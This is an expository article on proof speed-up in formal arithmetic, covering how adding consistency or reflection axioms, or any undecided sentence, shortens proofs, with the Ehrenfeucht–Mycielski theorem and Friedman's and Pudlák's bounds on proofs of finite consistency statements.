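# Proof speed-up from adding consistency or reflection axioms

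## Theories, proof length and the axioms that can be added

Adding a new axiom to a formal theory lets it prove more theorems and gives far shorter proofs of some theorems it could already prove. In mathematical logic, this shortening is called proof speed-up. The axioms that matter most here are consistency axioms, which state that a theory never proves a contradiction, and reflection axioms, which state that whatever a theory proves is true. A theorem whose shortest proof in the original theory would not fit into the observable universe may have a proof of a few pages once the theory's consistency is added as an axiom.

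Kurt Gödel raised the subject in 1936, in a short paper on how moving to a logic of higher order shortens proofs. Buss, in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, gives a modern statement of Gödel's theorem, which measures a proof's length in steps rather than symbols.

### Theories and formal proofs

A formal theory has a language, a list of axioms in that language, and rules for drawing conclusions. From here on, a theory T is a consistent set of axioms that contains basic arithmetic and that a computer program could list, together with the rules of first-order logic (the standard logic of "not", "and", "if", "every" and "some"). The usual example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has a symbol 0, a symbol S for "the next number after", and symbols for addition and multiplication. Its axioms are that 0 comes after no number, that different numbers have different successors, the four equations

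x + 0 = x,  x + Sy = S(x + y),  x × 0 = 0,  x × Sy = x × y + x,

and induction: for every formula A(x), if A holds of 0, and holds of Sx whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. There is one induction axiom for each formula, so the list is infinite, but a program can recognise every item on it.

Even elementary arithmetic, a theory far weaker than PA, can formalise almost all of finitary mathematics outside logic, according to Henk and Pakhomov (2016) in *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic*. Elementary arithmetic has exponentiation but allows induction only for formulas whose quantifiers all have an upper bound.

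A formal proof is a finite sequence of lines. Each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule such as modus ponens, which leads from A and "if A then B" to B. A proof can be written as a string of symbols, and a program can check it by comparing each line with the axioms and the earlier lines. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, makes being checkable by a program the one property that every notion of formal proof must have, and requires the check to take only polynomial time in the length of the string. However, no program can decide, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether PA proves it.

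The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. The proof length of a sentence φ in T, in symbols ‖φ‖_T, is the length of its shortest proof there. Modus ponens gives a simple example of how such lengths combine:

‖B‖_T ≤ ‖A‖_T + ‖A → B‖_T + |B| + a constant,

where |B| is the number of symbols in B, since one can write out the two shorter proofs and add B as a last line. A rival measure, the step count, is the number of lines however long each line is. The two can differ greatly, because a single line may hold a gigantic formula.

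Proof length is defined for a particular list of axioms rather than for the set of theorems that follow from it, because two lists with the same consequences can give the same theorem shortest proofs of very different lengths. The choice of logical rules matters less, since Pudlak shows that proofs can be translated between the commonly used calculi with only a polynomial increase in size.

Numerals also add to the length of a proof. The traditional numeral for n is n copies of the letter S followed by 0, so the numeral for a million has about a million symbols. Work on proof length uses binary numerals instead. Thirteen, which is 1101 in binary, is written as 1 + 2 × (0 + 2 × (1 + 2 × 1)). The numeral for n then has about log n symbols, and a million needs only twenty binary digits. A short sentence can therefore refer to a very large number, and much of what follows depends on this.

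### How arithmetic can talk about proofs

The variables of PA range over numbers, so proofs, which are strings, have to be coded as numbers. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, describe a simple code for strings of the letters a and b. The strings are listed with shorter ones first and those of equal length in alphabetical order, and the code of a string is its place in the list, counting from 0. The empty string gets 0, a gets 1, b gets 2, aa gets 3 and ab gets 4. A string of n letters has a code of roughly 2ⁿ, and the binary numeral for that code has about n digits. Mentioning a proof inside another proof therefore takes about as many symbols as the proof itself.

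Under such a code, "y is a proof in T of x" becomes a relation between two numbers, and an arithmetic formula, Proof_T(y, x), defines it. If ⌜φ⌝ is the code of φ, then the formula Prov_T(⌜φ⌝), short for "some y satisfies Proof_T(y, ⌜φ⌝)", expresses that T proves φ.

Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) is a Σ1 sentence, a claim that a computable search succeeds. Here the search runs through all strings for a proof of φ. If a Σ1 sentence is true, its search ends after finitely many steps, and a record of those steps serves as a proof of the sentence. So even Robinson arithmetic, which is essentially PA without induction, proves every true Σ1 sentence. In particular, whenever T proves φ, T also proves Prov_T(⌜φ⌝).

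The negation of a Σ1 sentence is a Π1 sentence, a claim that a search never succeeds, and no finite amount of searching can establish it. Con(T), the sentence that no proof in T ends in a contradiction, has this form: it is ¬Prov_T(⌜0 = 1⌝). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that no theory proves its own consistency. With ⊢ for "proves" and ⊬ for "does not prove":

T ⊬ Con(T).

Martin Löb found a more general theorem in 1955. One might expect T to prove, for any sentence φ at all, that if T proves φ then φ is true. Löb's theorem is that T proves this only for those φ that it proves anyway:

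if T ⊢ Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

When φ is 0 = 1, the implication on the left is equivalent to Con(T). If T proved Con(T), it would then prove 0 = 1, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem.

Both theorems assume that the formula Prov_T describes the axioms and rules of T in the natural way. This assumption matters because, as Henk and Pakhomov recall, Solomon Feferman constructed an artificial formula that is true of exactly the theorems of PA and for which PA proves the matching consistency statement. Here, Con(T) always has its natural form.

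A consistent theory can still prove false statements. A theory is sound if it proves only truths about the natural numbers, and Σ1-sound if it proves no false claim that a computable search succeeds. The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a proof of Con(PA) in PA, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out since PA is consistent. But it is not Σ1-sound, because it proves the false claim that a search for a contradiction in PA succeeds.

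### The possible additions, from weakest to strongest

The finite consistency statement Con_T(n) is the sentence that no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. For a given n, there are only finitely many strings to inspect, though their number is exponential in n, and the inspection yields a proof. T therefore proves Con_T(n) for each n, so adding one of these statements as an axiom brings no new theorems. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) reports that PA has shorter proofs of them than the full inspection, with length polynomial in n. T cannot prove Con(T), the single sentence that covers all n at once, so adding Con(T) as an axiom does bring new theorems.

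Reflection axioms go further. The local reflection axioms for T are all the sentences

Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ,

one for each sentence φ. T comes close to proving these. For any particular string p, it proves "if p is a proof of φ, then φ": either p is such a proof, in which case T proves φ, or it is not, and T can verify that. The step from each particular string to "some string" is the one T cannot make. By Löb's theorem, the reflection axiom for φ is new whenever T does not already prove φ.

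The axiom for 0 = 1 gives Con(T), so local reflection is at least as strong as consistency. It is in fact stronger, provided that T + Con(T) is consistent. Take the reflection axiom for the sentence ¬Con(T), which is

Prov_T(⌜¬Con(T)⌝) → ¬Con(T).

Suppose T + Con(T) proved the local reflection axiom "if T proves ¬Con(T), then ¬Con(T)". Together with Con(T), this axiom implies that T does not prove ¬Con(T), which is equivalent to the consistency of T + Con(T). T + Con(T) would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem if the theory is consistent. The same argument works for any sentence in place of Con(T), so adding a single sentence to T never yields all the local reflection axioms unless the result is inconsistent. *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (2022) uses an argument of this form for theories that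 also have variables for sets of numbers.

Uniform reflection allows formulas with a number variable. Its axioms are

∀x (Prov_T(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝) → φ(x)),

where the dot means that the numeral for x stands in the place of the variable. *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* (2019) gives an equivalent form that is easier to grasp: if T proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and every further instance, then φ holds of all numbers. The finite consistency statements fit this pattern exactly, since T proves each Con_T(n) but not the generalisation.

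Uniform reflection includes local reflection, because the formula need not contain the variable. It is also stronger, as provably total functions show. A computable function is provably total in T if T proves that it has a value for every input. Freund and Pakhomov discuss a function called F_ε0, which has a value for every input although PA cannot prove this. Adding uniform reflection to PA makes it provable, but adding local reflection does not. If PA proves φ, the local reflection axiom for φ adds nothing. If PA does not prove φ, then ¬Prov_PA(⌜φ⌝) is a true Π1 sentence, and the axiom follows from it. All of local reflection therefore follows from PA and true Π1 sentences, and adding such sentences to PA never yields new provably total functions. Con(PA) likewise adds theorems to PA but no provably total functions.

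For a sound T, then, each theory in the following list proves everything the one before it proves, and more:

T,  T + Con(T),  T + local reflection,  T + uniform reflection.

One can also restrict reflection to sentences of a given form. *On the conservation results for local reflection principles* (2023) explains that local reflection for a class of sentences expresses the soundness of T for that class, so reflection for Σ1 sentences is the formal counterpart of Σ1-soundness. Łełyk and Nicolai note that reflection for the simplest universal statements is equivalent to Con(T).

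The reflection rule allows one to infer φ only after proving Prov_T(⌜φ⌝), whereas local reflection adds axioms of the form "if T proves φ, then φ", which can also be used in an argument that merely supposes that T proves φ. Rohit Parikh introduced the rule in 1971, and Visser and Zoethout (2018), in *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle*, explain why it adds no theorems to a Σ1-sound T. If T proves the Σ1 sentence Prov_T(⌜φ⌝), that sentence is true, so T already has a proof of φ. That proof may be much longer than the one that uses the rule, which is why they call provability with the rule "fast provability".

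Σ1-soundness is essential here. Let T be PA + ¬Con(PA). T proves that 0 = 1 is provable in PA, and therefore that it is provable in T, since T has all the axioms of PA. One application of the rule then yields 0 = 1.

A stronger system can also have a richer language. If it proves no new theorems in the language of the original theory, logicians call it a conservative extension. Pudlak's typical example is the step from Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation for mathematics, to Gödel–Bernays set theory, which adds classes and axioms about them. Every theorem of Gödel–Bernays about sets alone is already provable in Zermelo–Fraenkel.

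### Speed-up and rates of growth

A system S has speed-up f over a weaker system T if some theorems φ of both satisfy

‖φ‖_T > f(‖φ‖_S).

With f(n) = 2ⁿ, for example, a sentence with a 100-symbol proof in S would have no proof in T of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) symbols or fewer. Speed-up results differ mainly in which functions f they allow. Some hold for one particular function, some for every provably total function of T, and the strongest for every computable function.

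The table shows how far apart these are. The tower function gives a stack of n twos, each the exponent of the one below.

| Growth | Example | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | n² | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Exponential | 2ⁿ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Tower | stack of n twos | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 2^65,536 |
| Provably total in PA | F_ω | 1 | 7 | over 121 million digits | more than a stack of 65,536 twos | larger still | larger still |
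| Computable, but not provably total in PA | F_ε0 | 1 | more than F_ω(7) | larger still | larger still | larger still | larger still |

Freund and Pakhomov set out the construction that produces the last two examples. Let F₀(n) be n + 1, and let each later function apply the one before it n + 1 times, starting from n. So F₁(n) is 2n + 1, F₂ is roughly exponential, and F₃ grows like the tower function. F_ω(n) is defined as F_{n+1}(n), so F_ω moves along the list as n grows and outgrows every function on it. The construction continues past F_ω through the infinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. F_ε0 is the first function in this sequence that PA cannot prove total.

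The tower function is non-elementary, meaning that it outgrows any fixed number of nested exponentials. Its value at 5 has 19,729 digits. PA proves it total, but elementary arithmetic does not, because the provably total functions of elementary arithmetic are exactly the elementary ones, as Henk and Pakhomov note. Similarly, for every Σ1-sound theory there is a total computable function that the theory cannot prove total. A program can list the functions that the theory proves total and compute a new function whose value at n is one more than the value of the nth listed function at n. The new function is computable and has a value for every input, but it differs from every function on the list, so the theory cannot prove it total.

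## Why any undecided sentence shortens some proofs without computable limit

Adding any sentence that a theory does not prove as a new axiom, not just a consistency statement, shortens some of the old proofs by more than any computable function can bound. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski proved this in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms* (1971). Gödel had announced this kind of speed-up without proof in 1936, and Buss credits Andrzej Mostowski, in a 1952 book, and Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski with proving it for length in symbols.

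Let T contain basic arithmetic, let φ be a sentence that T does not prove, and let T+φ be T with φ as an extra axiom. The theorem is that for every computable function f, T has a theorem ψ with

‖ψ‖_T > f(‖ψ‖_{T+φ}).

Here f can be the tower function, F_ε0, or anything else that a program can compute.

### The proof

Suppose the theorem fails. Then some computable f satisfies ‖ψ‖_T ≤ f(‖ψ‖_{T+φ}) for every theorem ψ of T. We can assume that f never decreases, because we can replace f(n) with the largest of f(0), …, f(n), which is also computable.

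Take any sentence χ at all. T+φ has a three-line proof of "φ or χ": the axiom φ, the logical axiom φ → (φ ∨ χ), and the conclusion φ ∨ χ by modus ponens. These lines contain φ four times and χ twice, so

‖φ ∨ χ‖_{T+φ} ≤ 4|φ| + 2|χ| + c

for a small constant c. If φ has 1,000 symbols and χ has 500, the proof has about 5,000.

Proving φ ∨ χ is harder in T alone, because T proves it exactly when T+¬φ proves χ. If T proves φ ∨ χ, then T+¬φ rules out φ and so proves χ. Conversely, if T+¬φ proves χ, then T proves ¬φ → χ, which is logically equivalent to φ ∨ χ.

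The supposed bound f lets a program decide whether T+¬φ proves χ. The program computes N = f(4|φ| + 2|χ| + c) and checks whether any string of at most N symbols is a proof of φ ∨ χ in T. If it finds one, T+¬φ proves χ. By the assumption on f, if φ ∨ χ were a theorem of T, it would have a proof of at most N symbols. So if the program finds none, T does not prove φ ∨ χ, and T+¬φ does not prove χ. The program always halts, so T+¬φ is decidable.

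No consistent theory U that contains Robinson arithmetic is decidable. Suppose a program could decide what U proves. List the formulas with one number variable as θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and let D be the set of numbers n for which U does not prove θ_n(n). A program could then also decide which numbers belong to D. Robinson arithmetic can define every set that a program can decide, so for some formula θ_d on the list, U proves θ_d(n) for each n in D and ¬θ_d(n) for every other n. If d is in D, then U proves θ_d(d), so d is not in D by the definition of D. If d is not in D, then U proves ¬θ_d(d), but by the definition of D it also proves θ_d(d), so U is inconsistent.

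Since T does not prove φ, T+¬φ is consistent and therefore undecidable, so the supposed f cannot exist. Every computable f fails for infinitely many theorems, because if it failed for only finitely many, we could raise it to cover them.

The program in this argument halts because only finitely many strings have at most N symbols. A limit on the number of steps still allows infinitely many proofs, so Richard Statman's corresponding theorem for step counts needs a different argument.

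### A true axiom and a false one

Let T be PA and let φ be Con(PA), which PA does not prove. The theorem concerns sentences of the form "PA is consistent, or χ". PA + Con(PA) proves every sentence of this form in three lines. PA can prove one only if χ follows in PA from the assumption that PA is inconsistent, and that derivation may be enormously long.

Now let φ be ¬Con(PA). This sentence is false, and PA does not prove it because PA is sound. The theorem therefore applies, and PA + ¬Con(PA) also has speed-up over PA beyond every computable function. Here the relevant sentences have the form "PA is inconsistent, or χ", where PA + Con(PA) proves χ. Each is true only because χ is true, yet the short proof derives it from the false alternative. The same three lines prove the false sentence "PA is inconsistent, or 0 = 1", so a reader learns nothing about χ from the short proof alone.

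More generally, whenever T proves neither φ nor ¬φ, adding either one gives speed-up beyond every computable function, even though only one of the two can be true. For example, if Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory without the axiom of choice is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes that axiom, so adding either the axiom or its negation gives this speed-up. Even a sentence φ that T refutes satisfies the condition of the theorem, but T+φ is then inconsistent and has a short proof of every sentence.

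Such speed-up is therefore no evidence that an axiom is true, since adding any undecided sentence makes some proofs enormously shorter. One might still argue for an axiom from its fruitfulness, but the argument would have to rest on which theorems get shorter proofs.

### Which theorems have shorter proofs

The proof by contradiction shows that suitable sentences χ exist but does not produce one. For any single function f, self-reference produces examples. Calude and Staiger (2022), in *Long and short proofs*, discuss a sentence stating that it has no proof in PA with fewer than N symbols. PA proves this sentence, but if PA is consistent, every proof of it has at least N symbols. If N exceeds 10⁸⁰, a crude estimate of the number of particles of ordinary matter in the universe, nobody could write the proof down even with one symbol on each particle.

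A small change adapts this sentence to an arbitrary new axiom φ. For each number k, let δ be the sentence

"φ, or no proof of δ in T has fewer than f(k) symbols".

If T had a proof of δ with fewer than f(k) symbols, T would also prove that this short proof exists. That would rule out the second alternative and leave φ, which T does not prove. So every proof of δ in T has at least f(k) symbols. T does prove δ, by checking every string with fewer than f(k) symbols. T+φ proves δ from φ in three lines, whose length grows only like log k because k is written as a binary numeral. Once k is large enough, the proof in T+φ has fewer than k symbols, while the shortest proof in T has at least f(k).

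This gives an explicit list of examples for f, but no explicit list works for all computable functions at once. Suppose a program can tell which sentences belong to a set A of theorems of T. For each n, another program can then list all proofs in T+φ of at most n symbols, search for a proof in T of each conclusion that belongs to A, and report the length of the longest proof found. Every search ends because A contains only theorems of T, so the reported length is a computable bound on how much φ shortens the proofs of theorems in A.

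Carl (2014) uses this method in *A Note on the Decidability of the Necessity of Axioms* to show that no program can decide, given a proof in T+φ, whether T alone proves the conclusion. If a program could, the search just described would work for every theorem of T, contradicting the theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski. In one of Carl's cases, no program can decide for every theorem proved with the axiom of choice whether it can be proved without that axiom. Nor can any program compute, from a theorem of PA, how complex the formulas in the induction axioms used to prove it must be. Mathematicians may still settle such questions in particular cases.

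Calude and Staiger present a result from Juris Hartmanis's 1976 paper, *On effective speed-up and long proofs of trivial theorems in formal theories*. One can effectively construct infinite sets of theorems that a program M recognises with a computable limit on its memory, but whose proofs in T are as long as those of T's hardest theorems. Hartmanis called these theorems "trivially true". They can all be of the form "program P never halts on input v". Calude and Staiger also give a version for shortest proofs. For any computable function f, one can find an infinite set of theorems, each with a shortest proof at least as long as f applied to the amount of memory M needs to recognise that theorem.

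The computable function must be chosen before Hartmanis's set. Calude and Staiger at one point describe the proofs of the theorems in this set as growing faster than any computable function of the theorem's length. But the proofs for one fixed set cannot outgrow every computable function, because a program could use M to find all the members of a given length and then search for their proofs.

Hartmanis's theorems also show that a theorem can have only long proofs without being deep. For statements that programs never halt, adding the axiom that M accepts only true statements removes the extra length, because each theorem then follows from a record of M's computation. If f grows fast enough, T cannot prove this axiom, since otherwise T would have the short proofs too.

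Such sentences are very different from those of ordinary mathematics. Pudlak points out that finite consistency statements give more explicit examples, but the speed-up is smaller and the condition is stronger, since the larger theory must prove Con(T).

### The exact condition for unlimited speed-up

Di Paola's *A theorem on shortening the length of proof in formal systems of arithmetic* (1975) compares the lengths of proofs in T and in T with an undecided sentence added. It considers the instances F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on of a single formula F, rather than arbitrary theorems. F represents a set whose members a program can list.

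Solomon (1978), in *Some results on measure independent Gödel speed-ups*, generalised Di Paola's theorem and found a necessary and sufficient condition for speed-up beyond every computable function. A consistent theory S that extends T has this speed-up over T if and only if no program can list exactly the new theorems, meaning the sentences that S proves and T leaves undecided. The result does not depend on a particular measure of proof length, but the reasoning is easiest to follow when length is counted in symbols.

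Suppose a program could list the new theorems. For any proof in S, one could run that program while searching for a proof of the same conclusion in T. One of the two must succeed, because the conclusion is either new or a theorem of T. Doing this for every proof in S of at most n symbols, and taking the length of the longest proof found in T, gives a computable bound.

Now suppose instead that a computable, non-decreasing bound f exists. For each n-symbol proof in S, a program can check all strings of at most f(n) symbols for a proof of the same conclusion in T. If there is none, the conclusion is new and the program adds it to a list, so every new theorem eventually appears there.

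Royer's *Two recursion theoretic characterizations of proof speed-ups* (1989) extends the question to whether the savings occur within a chosen set A of formulas, such as theorems of a particular kind. Royer's condition concerns separating the new theorems from A, and is modelled on Raymond Smullyan's earlier account of incompleteness, which rests on the impossibility of effectively separating the provable formulas from the refutable ones. When A consists of theorems of T, the speed-up on A exceeds every computable function if and only if no program can list a set that contains all the new theorems and no member of A. If A contains every theorem of T, this is Solomon's condition. If a program can decide whether any given formula is in A, it can also list everything outside A, so the speed-up on A has a computable bound.

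Royer's condition lets us ask whether a new axiom shortens proofs of theorems in a particular set, which is more useful than asking whether it shortens any proofs at all. But to apply the condition to the theorems that number theorists care about, for example, we would first have to describe that set precisely.

### Where the argument stops

Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski themselves assumed that T+¬φ is undecidable. This holds whenever T includes basic arithmetic and does not prove φ, but the theorem also covers theories without arithmetic, as long as T+¬φ is undecidable.

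If T is decidable, no stronger system can have unlimited speed-up over it. A program can decide which sentences of at most n symbols are theorems of T, find a shortest proof of each, and output the length g(n) of the longest of these proofs. A theorem of T with a proof of n symbols in the stronger system has at most n symbols itself, since it is the last line of that proof. It therefore has a proof in T of at most g(n) symbols.

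Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication, is decidable. For one of its standard lists of axioms, Pakhomov (2020), in *Speedups for elementary geometry and Presburger arithmetic*, gives the explicit bound

2^(2^(2^(|ψ|^C)))

on the length of the shortest proof of a true sentence ψ, where C is a constant. Large savings are still possible below this limit: Daoud and Pakhomov (2025), in *Speedup for Presburger Arithmetic*, find a double-exponential speed-up between two lists of axioms for the same theorems.

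Undecidability of T alone is not enough, as group theory shows. A group is a set with an operation that satisfies a few simple laws. It is Abelian if it also satisfies the commutative law φ, which says that xy = yx for all x and y. Calude and Staiger list the first-order theory of groups as undecidable and the theory of Abelian groups as decidable. A sentence is a theorem of group theory exactly when it follows both with φ added and with ¬φ added. If the theory of non-Abelian groups, which adds ¬φ, were also decidable, a program could decide group theory by checking both cases. The theory with ¬φ is therefore undecidable, so adding φ to group theory gives speed-up beyond every computable function.

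There is a computable limit on how much adding ¬φ, the axiom that some pair of elements does not commute, can shorten proofs. Given a proof that uses this axiom, a program can decide whether the conclusion also holds in all Abelian groups. If it does, the conclusion is a theorem of group theory, and a search will find a proof without the extra axiom.

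## How a consistency axiom shortens proofs of finite consistency

The undecidability argument shows that no computable function bounds how much adding Con(T) can shorten proofs in T, but its examples are artificial. The finite consistency statements are more natural, and logicians know fairly exactly how long a proof of each one in T must be.

T + Con(T) proves every Con_T(n) by instantiation. After a short derivation Con(T) takes the form ∀x Con_T(x), and then three lines are enough:

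∀x Con_T(x),  ∀x Con_T(x) → Con_T(n),  Con_T(n).

Only the numeral for n changes from one case to the next, and it has about log n symbols. For some constant C and all n above 1, therefore,

‖Con_T(n)‖_{T+Con(T)} ≤ C log n.

T alone needs far more. Harvey Friedman showed this in an unpublished manuscript of 1979, and Pudlak published a stronger version in 1986. For some ε > 0 and every n,

‖Con_T(n)‖_T > n^ε.

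Since n is 2^(log n), the proof in T is exponentially longer than the one in T + Con(T). The result is a finite version of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. T can prove that it has no contradiction of at most n symbols, but the length of its shortest proof of this grows faster than any power of log n.

### The lower bound

The proof follows a standard proof of Gödel's theorem and keeps track of lengths. This version is close to the one Friedman posted to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics in *774: Goedel's Second: Proofs/2* (2017).

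Let h(m) be the number of symbols that T needs to confirm a proof of m symbols. More exactly, whenever T proves a sentence φ in at most m symbols, T also proves "φ has a proof in T of at most m symbols", and does so in at most h(m) symbols. By self-reference there is a sentence A for which T has a short proof of

A ↔ "no proof of A in T has at most m symbols".

Suppose A had a proof of at most m symbols. T would then prove in h(m) symbols that this proof exists. T would also prove, in little more than m symbols, that A has no such proof, because this follows from A. Together, these proofs would give a contradiction in T of about h(m) + m symbols. T is consistent, so every proof of A has more than m symbols, and A is true.

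T can go through the same reasoning itself. It cannot assume its own consistency, but the reasoning only requires that T has no contradiction of at most n symbols, where n is about h(m) + m. So T proves

Con_T(n) → A.

This proof is short because T can carry out the argument once for a variable m and then substitute the particular number. The proof's length grows as some power of log n.

Suppose T proves Con_T(n) in ℓ symbols. Adding the short proof that Con_T(n) implies A gives a proof of A with little more than ℓ symbols. Every proof of A has more than m symbols, so ℓ cannot be much smaller than m. If h(m) is m^k, then m is about n^(1/k), so ℓ is at least n^ε for any ε below 1/k once n is large.

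The last step is to show that h grows only polynomially. Checking a proof takes polynomial time, and a record of the computation can be expressed in T. The record is correct if each small group of its symbols has a permitted form. There are polynomially many groups, and T has a short proof that each one has a permitted form. Pudlak shows that this works even in Robinson arithmetic.

The exponent depends on how well one estimates h. In 1979 Friedman took h(m) to be m² and applied it twice, which gave n^(1/4). His later version applies it once and gives n^(1/2). He now thinks that h is close to linear, perhaps with a logarithmic factor, and in that case the bound is close to n itself. In 1987 Pudlak raised the lower bound to the order of

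n / (log n)²,

for a calculus with one extra rule. The rule lets a proof introduce a name for an object as soon as the proof has established that such an object exists, as mathematicians do when they write "let c be such a number". Nobody has proved that this rule makes proofs substantially shorter, although it appears to do so in some cases.

### Conditions on the theory and its formalisation

The general lower bound holds for every consistent theory T that contains Robinson arithmetic and whose axioms each have a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. The usual axiom lists for PA and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory meet this condition.

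The arithmetic formula for "x is a proof in T of y" also has to be efficient. The choice of coding hardly matters for Gödel's original theorem, provided that the formula is natural, but the finite version requires every true instance of the formula to have a proof of polynomial length. This rules out the older way of coding syntax with numerals made of n copies of S. With those numerals, writing Con_T(n) would take more than n symbols, so instantiating Con(T) would save little or nothing.

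Friedman stresses that these details affect the estimates. He wanted definite figures for formal systems close to mathematical practice, and wrote in 2017 that the state of that project was unclear. The theorems above do not specify the constants, so they do not determine the length of the shortest proof of Con_PA(1,000).

### The upper bound

T can do better than checking every string of at most n symbols, by proving that every line of every short proof is true.

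By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, no formula of T defines truth for all of T's sentences. But for each number d, there is a formula that defines truth for formulas of depth at most d. A formula's depth is the largest number of connectives and quantifiers nested inside one another. One builds these partial truth definitions in stages, from smaller depths to larger ones. For example, "if A then B" is true when A is not true or B is true. A and B have smaller depth, so an earlier stage has already defined truth for them.

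Written out naively, each stage mentions the previous truth definition at least twice, so the formulas double in length at every stage. Jeanne Ferrante and Charles Rackoff found a way round this in 1979. Suppose a definition contains "if R(a) then R(b)", which mentions R twice. One can replace it with the statement that there are two values u and v, each 0 or 1, such that

- for z equal to a or b, R(z) holds exactly when the value belonging to z is 1, and
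- if u is 1, then v is 1.

Here u belongs to a and v to b. The new statement contains R once, so repeating the construction d times gives a formula of only polynomial length.

Fix n, and let B(x) be the statement that every line is true in every T-proof of at most x symbols whose formulas have depth at most n. T proves B(0), and it proves that B(x) implies B(x + 1), because T's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. Both proofs have length polynomial in n. T then derives B(n) from B(0) by applying modus ponens n times. A proof of at most n symbols cannot contain a formula of depth greater than n, and 0 = 1 is not true, so B(n) implies Con_T(n).

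The truth definition changes with n, so this method gives a separate proof for each n, not a single proof of Con(T). It works for finitely axiomatised theories that can code finite sequences of their objects. Pudlák extended it to PA and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, whose axioms include infinite schemes.

He also reduced the polynomial bound to a linear one for the finitely axiomatised theories. One can rewrite an n-symbol proof of a contradiction so that its formulas have depth of order √n. A truth definition for formulas of depth d needs supporting proofs of about d² symbols, which is about n when d = √n. To reach B(n) without proving B for each smaller number in turn, T can use a narrower property that addition and multiplication preserve and build n from its binary digits, in about (log n)² symbols.

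A proof of Con_T(n) in T is not independent evidence that T is consistent. The argument relies on the truth of T's own axioms, and an inconsistent theory would prove Con_T(n) too.

### A worked size: n = 2^1000

Let n be 2^1000, which is about 10^301. Its binary logarithm is 1,000. The table ignores all constants.

| Proof of Con_T(2^1000) | Growth | Number of symbols |
|---|---|---|
| In T + Con(T) | log n | 1,000 |
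| In T, at least (Friedman's bound of 1979) | n^(1/4) | 10^75 |
| In T, at least (his later version) | n^(1/2) | 10^150 |
| In T, at least (Pudlak's bound of 1987) | n / (log n)² | 10^295 |
| In T, at most (the linear upper bound) | n | 10^301 |
| In T, by checking every string | exponential in n | exponential in 10^301 |

The first figure would be several thousand symbols in practice, because each binary digit of the numeral takes a few symbols to write, but a proof of that length still fits on a few pages. The 1987 bound implies that the shortest proof in T has far more symbols than the observable universe has particles.

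Timothy Chow raised almost exactly this case in 2018. He asked how long a proof must be to show that PA has no proof of 0 = S0 with fewer than 2^1000 symbols, and he was interested in whether such a proof could help persuade Edward Nelson, a mathematician who doubted PA's consistency. Chow thought it plausible, though not clear, that PA itself had a proof of fewer than 2^1000 symbols. Urquhart's *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent* (2018) answered with Pudlak's lower bound of n/(log n)². If we ignore constants, this bound allows a proof shorter than 2^1000 symbols, but by a factor of at most a million. Such a proof would be too long for Nelson or anyone else to read, whether or not he accepted its axioms.

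### Consistency up to much larger numbers

So far the saving is exponential, because the numeral for n has log n symbols. It becomes much larger if a short definition takes the place of the numeral. Let f be a computable function that T proves total, and write Con_T(f(n)) for the sentence

"f(n) has some value y, and no proof in T of at most y symbols ends in a contradiction".

T + Con(T) proves this sentence in about log n symbols. The proof starts from the fact that f has a value for every input, substitutes n for the input, and applies Con(T) to the result.

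T by itself needs at least f(n)^ε symbols to prove Con_T(f(n)), for some ε > 0. Let m be the value of f(n). If a program can check the equation "f(n) = m" quickly, T can prove it in a number of symbols that is only a power of log m. Combining this proof with a proof of Con_T(f(n)) gives a proof of Con_T(m), which must be longer than some fixed power of m. The proof of "f(n) = m" contributes little to that length, so nearly all of the symbols must come from the proof of Con_T(f(n)).

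The condition that a program can check "f(n) = m" quickly does not restrict the result in any important way. If f fails the condition, we can replace it with the function whose value at n is 2^s, where s is the number of steps that some program takes to compute f(n). The new function grows at least as fast as f, and its values are easy to check because they are large.

Take the tower function as f, and 5 as n. The tower function has the value 2^65,536 there, whose binary logarithm is 2^16. Pudlak's 1987 bound then gives

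2^65,536 / 2^32 = 2^65,504

symbols for the proof in T, a number with 19,719 digits. T + Con(T) needs a proof that the tower function is total, which it writes once, plus a few lines that contain the numeral 5. Moving from 5 to 6 does not lengthen those lines, since 5 and 6 are 101 and 110 in binary. The lower bound for T, however, rises from a number with 19,719 digits to one whose number of digits itself has 19,728 digits.

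The speed-up of T + Con(T) over T is therefore non-elementary whenever T proves the tower function total, as PA does. More generally, suppose T proves that some function g is total. Then there is a function f, also provably total in T, such that f(n)^ε exceeds g(n) for large n. The proof in T + Con(T) has fewer than n symbols once n is large, so T + Con(T) has speed-up g over T. For PA, g can be any function in the fast-growing sequence before F_ε0, including F_ω. For elementary arithmetic, g can only be an elementary function.

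As Pudlak presents it, this argument reaches only provably total functions, whereas Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem covers every computable function. The limit comes from the form of the sentences, which state that f(n) has a value. A conditional version avoids it:

"if y is the value of f(n), then no proof in T of at most y symbols ends in a contradiction".

Con(T) implies this conditional in about log n symbols for every computable f, whether or not T can prove f total. A proof in T alone still needs at least f(n)^ε symbols, since combining a shorter one with the short proof of "f(n) = m" would again give too short a proof of Con_T(m). So finite consistency can also give speed-up beyond every computable function, as Buss notes for second-order arithmetic over PA and for each higher order over the one below. However, a short proof of the conditional does not establish that f(n) exists.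 If f is not provably total, proving that f(n) exists may take a separate long proof.

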